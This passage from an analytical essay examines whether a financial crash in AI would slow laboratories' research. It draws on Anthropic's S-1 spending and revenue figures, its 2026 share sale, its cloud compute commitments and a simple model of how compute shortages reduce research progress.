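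Laboratories may also prefer to use their chips for research rather than sell access to them. In August, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) discussed a shift of compute from serving customers to training "as RSI draws near" with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. According to 许, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Dylan Patel explained the shift by saying that laboratories expect a much higher return from improving their own models than from selling tokens.

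If used carelessly, this reply would protect Patel's forecast from any commercial failure, because a believer could attribute any revenue shortfall to compute being used for research. The accounts in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, give the reply some independent support. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers.

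Anthropic's returns were not weak. Its revenue for that half-year was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz (2026) called this "not good growth" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Lorica (2026) noted in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute had risen from $0.40 to $2.08.

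So the argument from weak returns applies better to the cloud companies that Chanos criticises than to the laboratory that METR studied. But Lorica and his guest, the investor Evangelos Simoudis, also discussed how much Anthropic depends on coding. Fast growth in one kind of work fits Patel's picture of a narrow system, but it is weaker evidence that the same models will soon be good at everything else.

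### How a shortage of money would slow research

A crash could also make Patel wrong by delaying the research. Laboratories need money for compute, and a shortage of compute would slow their progress. The simple model of research used earlier, in which progress equals effort^a × compute^(1−a), gives a rough estimate of how much. With *a* = 0.5, halving the compute for experiments cuts the rate of progress by about 29%, and research effort would have to double to make up the loss. With *a* = 0.3, the cut is about 38%, and effort would have to rise fivefold.

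A crash is more likely to slow the growth of compute than to remove chips that a laboratory already has. Suppose a laboratory's compute for experiments doubles each year instead of quadrupling. After one year, it has half the compute it would otherwise have had, and progress is 29% slower. After two years, it has a quarter, and progress is half as fast.

These figures assume constant research effort, which is reasonable while people do most of the work. But automated researchers, like experiments, need chips. If AI did all the research and the laboratory lost half its chips, both effort and experiments would halve, and so would progress, whatever the value of *a*. Automated research would therefore be more exposed to a shortage of money than research by people. A laboratory could protect it for a while by moving chips from customers to research, but it would lose those customers' payments.

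The formula may also understate the drawbacks of running smaller experiments. A laboratory short of compute might test an idea like the transformer on a small model, see little benefit and drop it. Davidson and James Tillman discuss this problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

Lenders could cause much of the shortage. Dylan Patel expects about $11 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029, with more than $5 trillion of it borrowed, 许 reports. If lenders supplied only half of the borrowed money, total spending would fall by about 23%. If compute for experiments fell in the same proportion, progress would be about 12% slower at *a* = 0.5. The delay would be this modest only if technology companies still invested about $6 trillion of their own cash, which they might not do after a crash.

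### How soon a laboratory would feel it

Chips already running don't stop when share prices fall, and contracts give the next batch some protection. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and Kahn puts the total at up to $750 billion, including deals to lease chips. More than 80% of the $475 billion is with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which are better able to survive a crash than most suppliers.

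Smaller suppliers are less secure, and Anthropic has agreements with two of them, Nscale and Lambda. Many neoclouds can borrow cheaply only because Nvidia guarantees part of their revenue or their rent. Parekh cites SemiAnalysis's figure of $530 billion for Nvidia's gross off-balance-sheet guarantees, up from $184 billion a quarter earlier. SemiAnalysis thought neoclouds might shrink considerably without this support. Parekh expects signed deals to be safe but new ones to be slower and smaller under Colette Kress, Nvidia's cautious interim chief executive.

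A data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so if a project loses its funding in late 2026, the loss of compute would mostly be felt in 2028 and later. If AI matches the best researchers within months, as Patel thinks possible, the shortage would come too late to prevent it. If that takes the full two years, the shortage would roughly coincide with his compressed year, when automated researchers would need the most chips.

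Anthropic's commitments to pay for compute protect its access to chips, but they could also ruin the company. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not anyone uses its models, while many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers' contracts guaranteed it only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. If many customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the idle chips, and it could use them for research until its money ran low. A commercial slump might therefore speed up research for some months before slowing it badly.

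### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public during the sell-off, which tested whether investors would still pay for AI research. Investors could read about the company's plans in its S-1, which Mowshowitz reads as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan. He adds that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

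Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Trading began on 19 November, as the main American share indexes reached seven-month lows over worries about AI. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's (2026) *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. A day later the total raised had reached $119.5 billion, according to Dina's (2026) *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*.

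The fall in AI shares probably reduced the IPO price. Anthropic began trading as a $1.5 trillion company (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), but people had originally expected $2 trillion, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026). At that higher value, the same shares would have raised about a third more, or some $27 billion. That is more than Anthropic would spend on research computing in a year at its rate in the first half of 2026.

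Anthropic was not short of cash before the sale. It had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, Lorica notes. Stan reports a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but much of it was a one-off charge. Mowshowitz explains that an $80 billion loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value, and that cash flow in the first half of the year was positive.

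At the first half's rate, $131.7 billion would pay for almost seven years of research computing. If that spending tripled every year, the money would run out during the second year. The compute commitments are much larger. Anthropic may not receive all the money from the share sale, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provides for existing holders to sell shares and keep the proceeds. Even if it received the whole $119.5 billion, it would have about $250 billion, roughly half the lowest figure for its commitments. It would need more than three years of revenue at the third quarter's rate to cover the rest, with nothing left for salaries. Losing customers is therefore a greater danger to its research than a low share price.

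The shares soon fell below the offer price, dropping as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closing that day at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By the morning of 2 December they had recovered to $112.71 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain*), and two days later they reached a new high of $124.17 (钛媒体, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*). None of this changed the amount Anthropic had already raised. A lasting fall would matter more, because the company would have to sell a larger share of itself to raise the next $100 billion, and staff who are paid partly in shares might leave.

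Neither the earlier fall nor the recovery is good evidence about whether Patel is right. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares regardless of what their managers think about superintelligence.

Anthropic's share sale shows that one leading laboratory could raise a great deal of money in a bad month. But Anthropic was an unusually strong candidate, with revenue growing faster than almost any other company's, and it had some help from Nvidia, the boom's main financier. Parekh lists $10 billion for the sale among Nvidia's investments and guarantees. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 and may have to do so without as much help from Nvidia.
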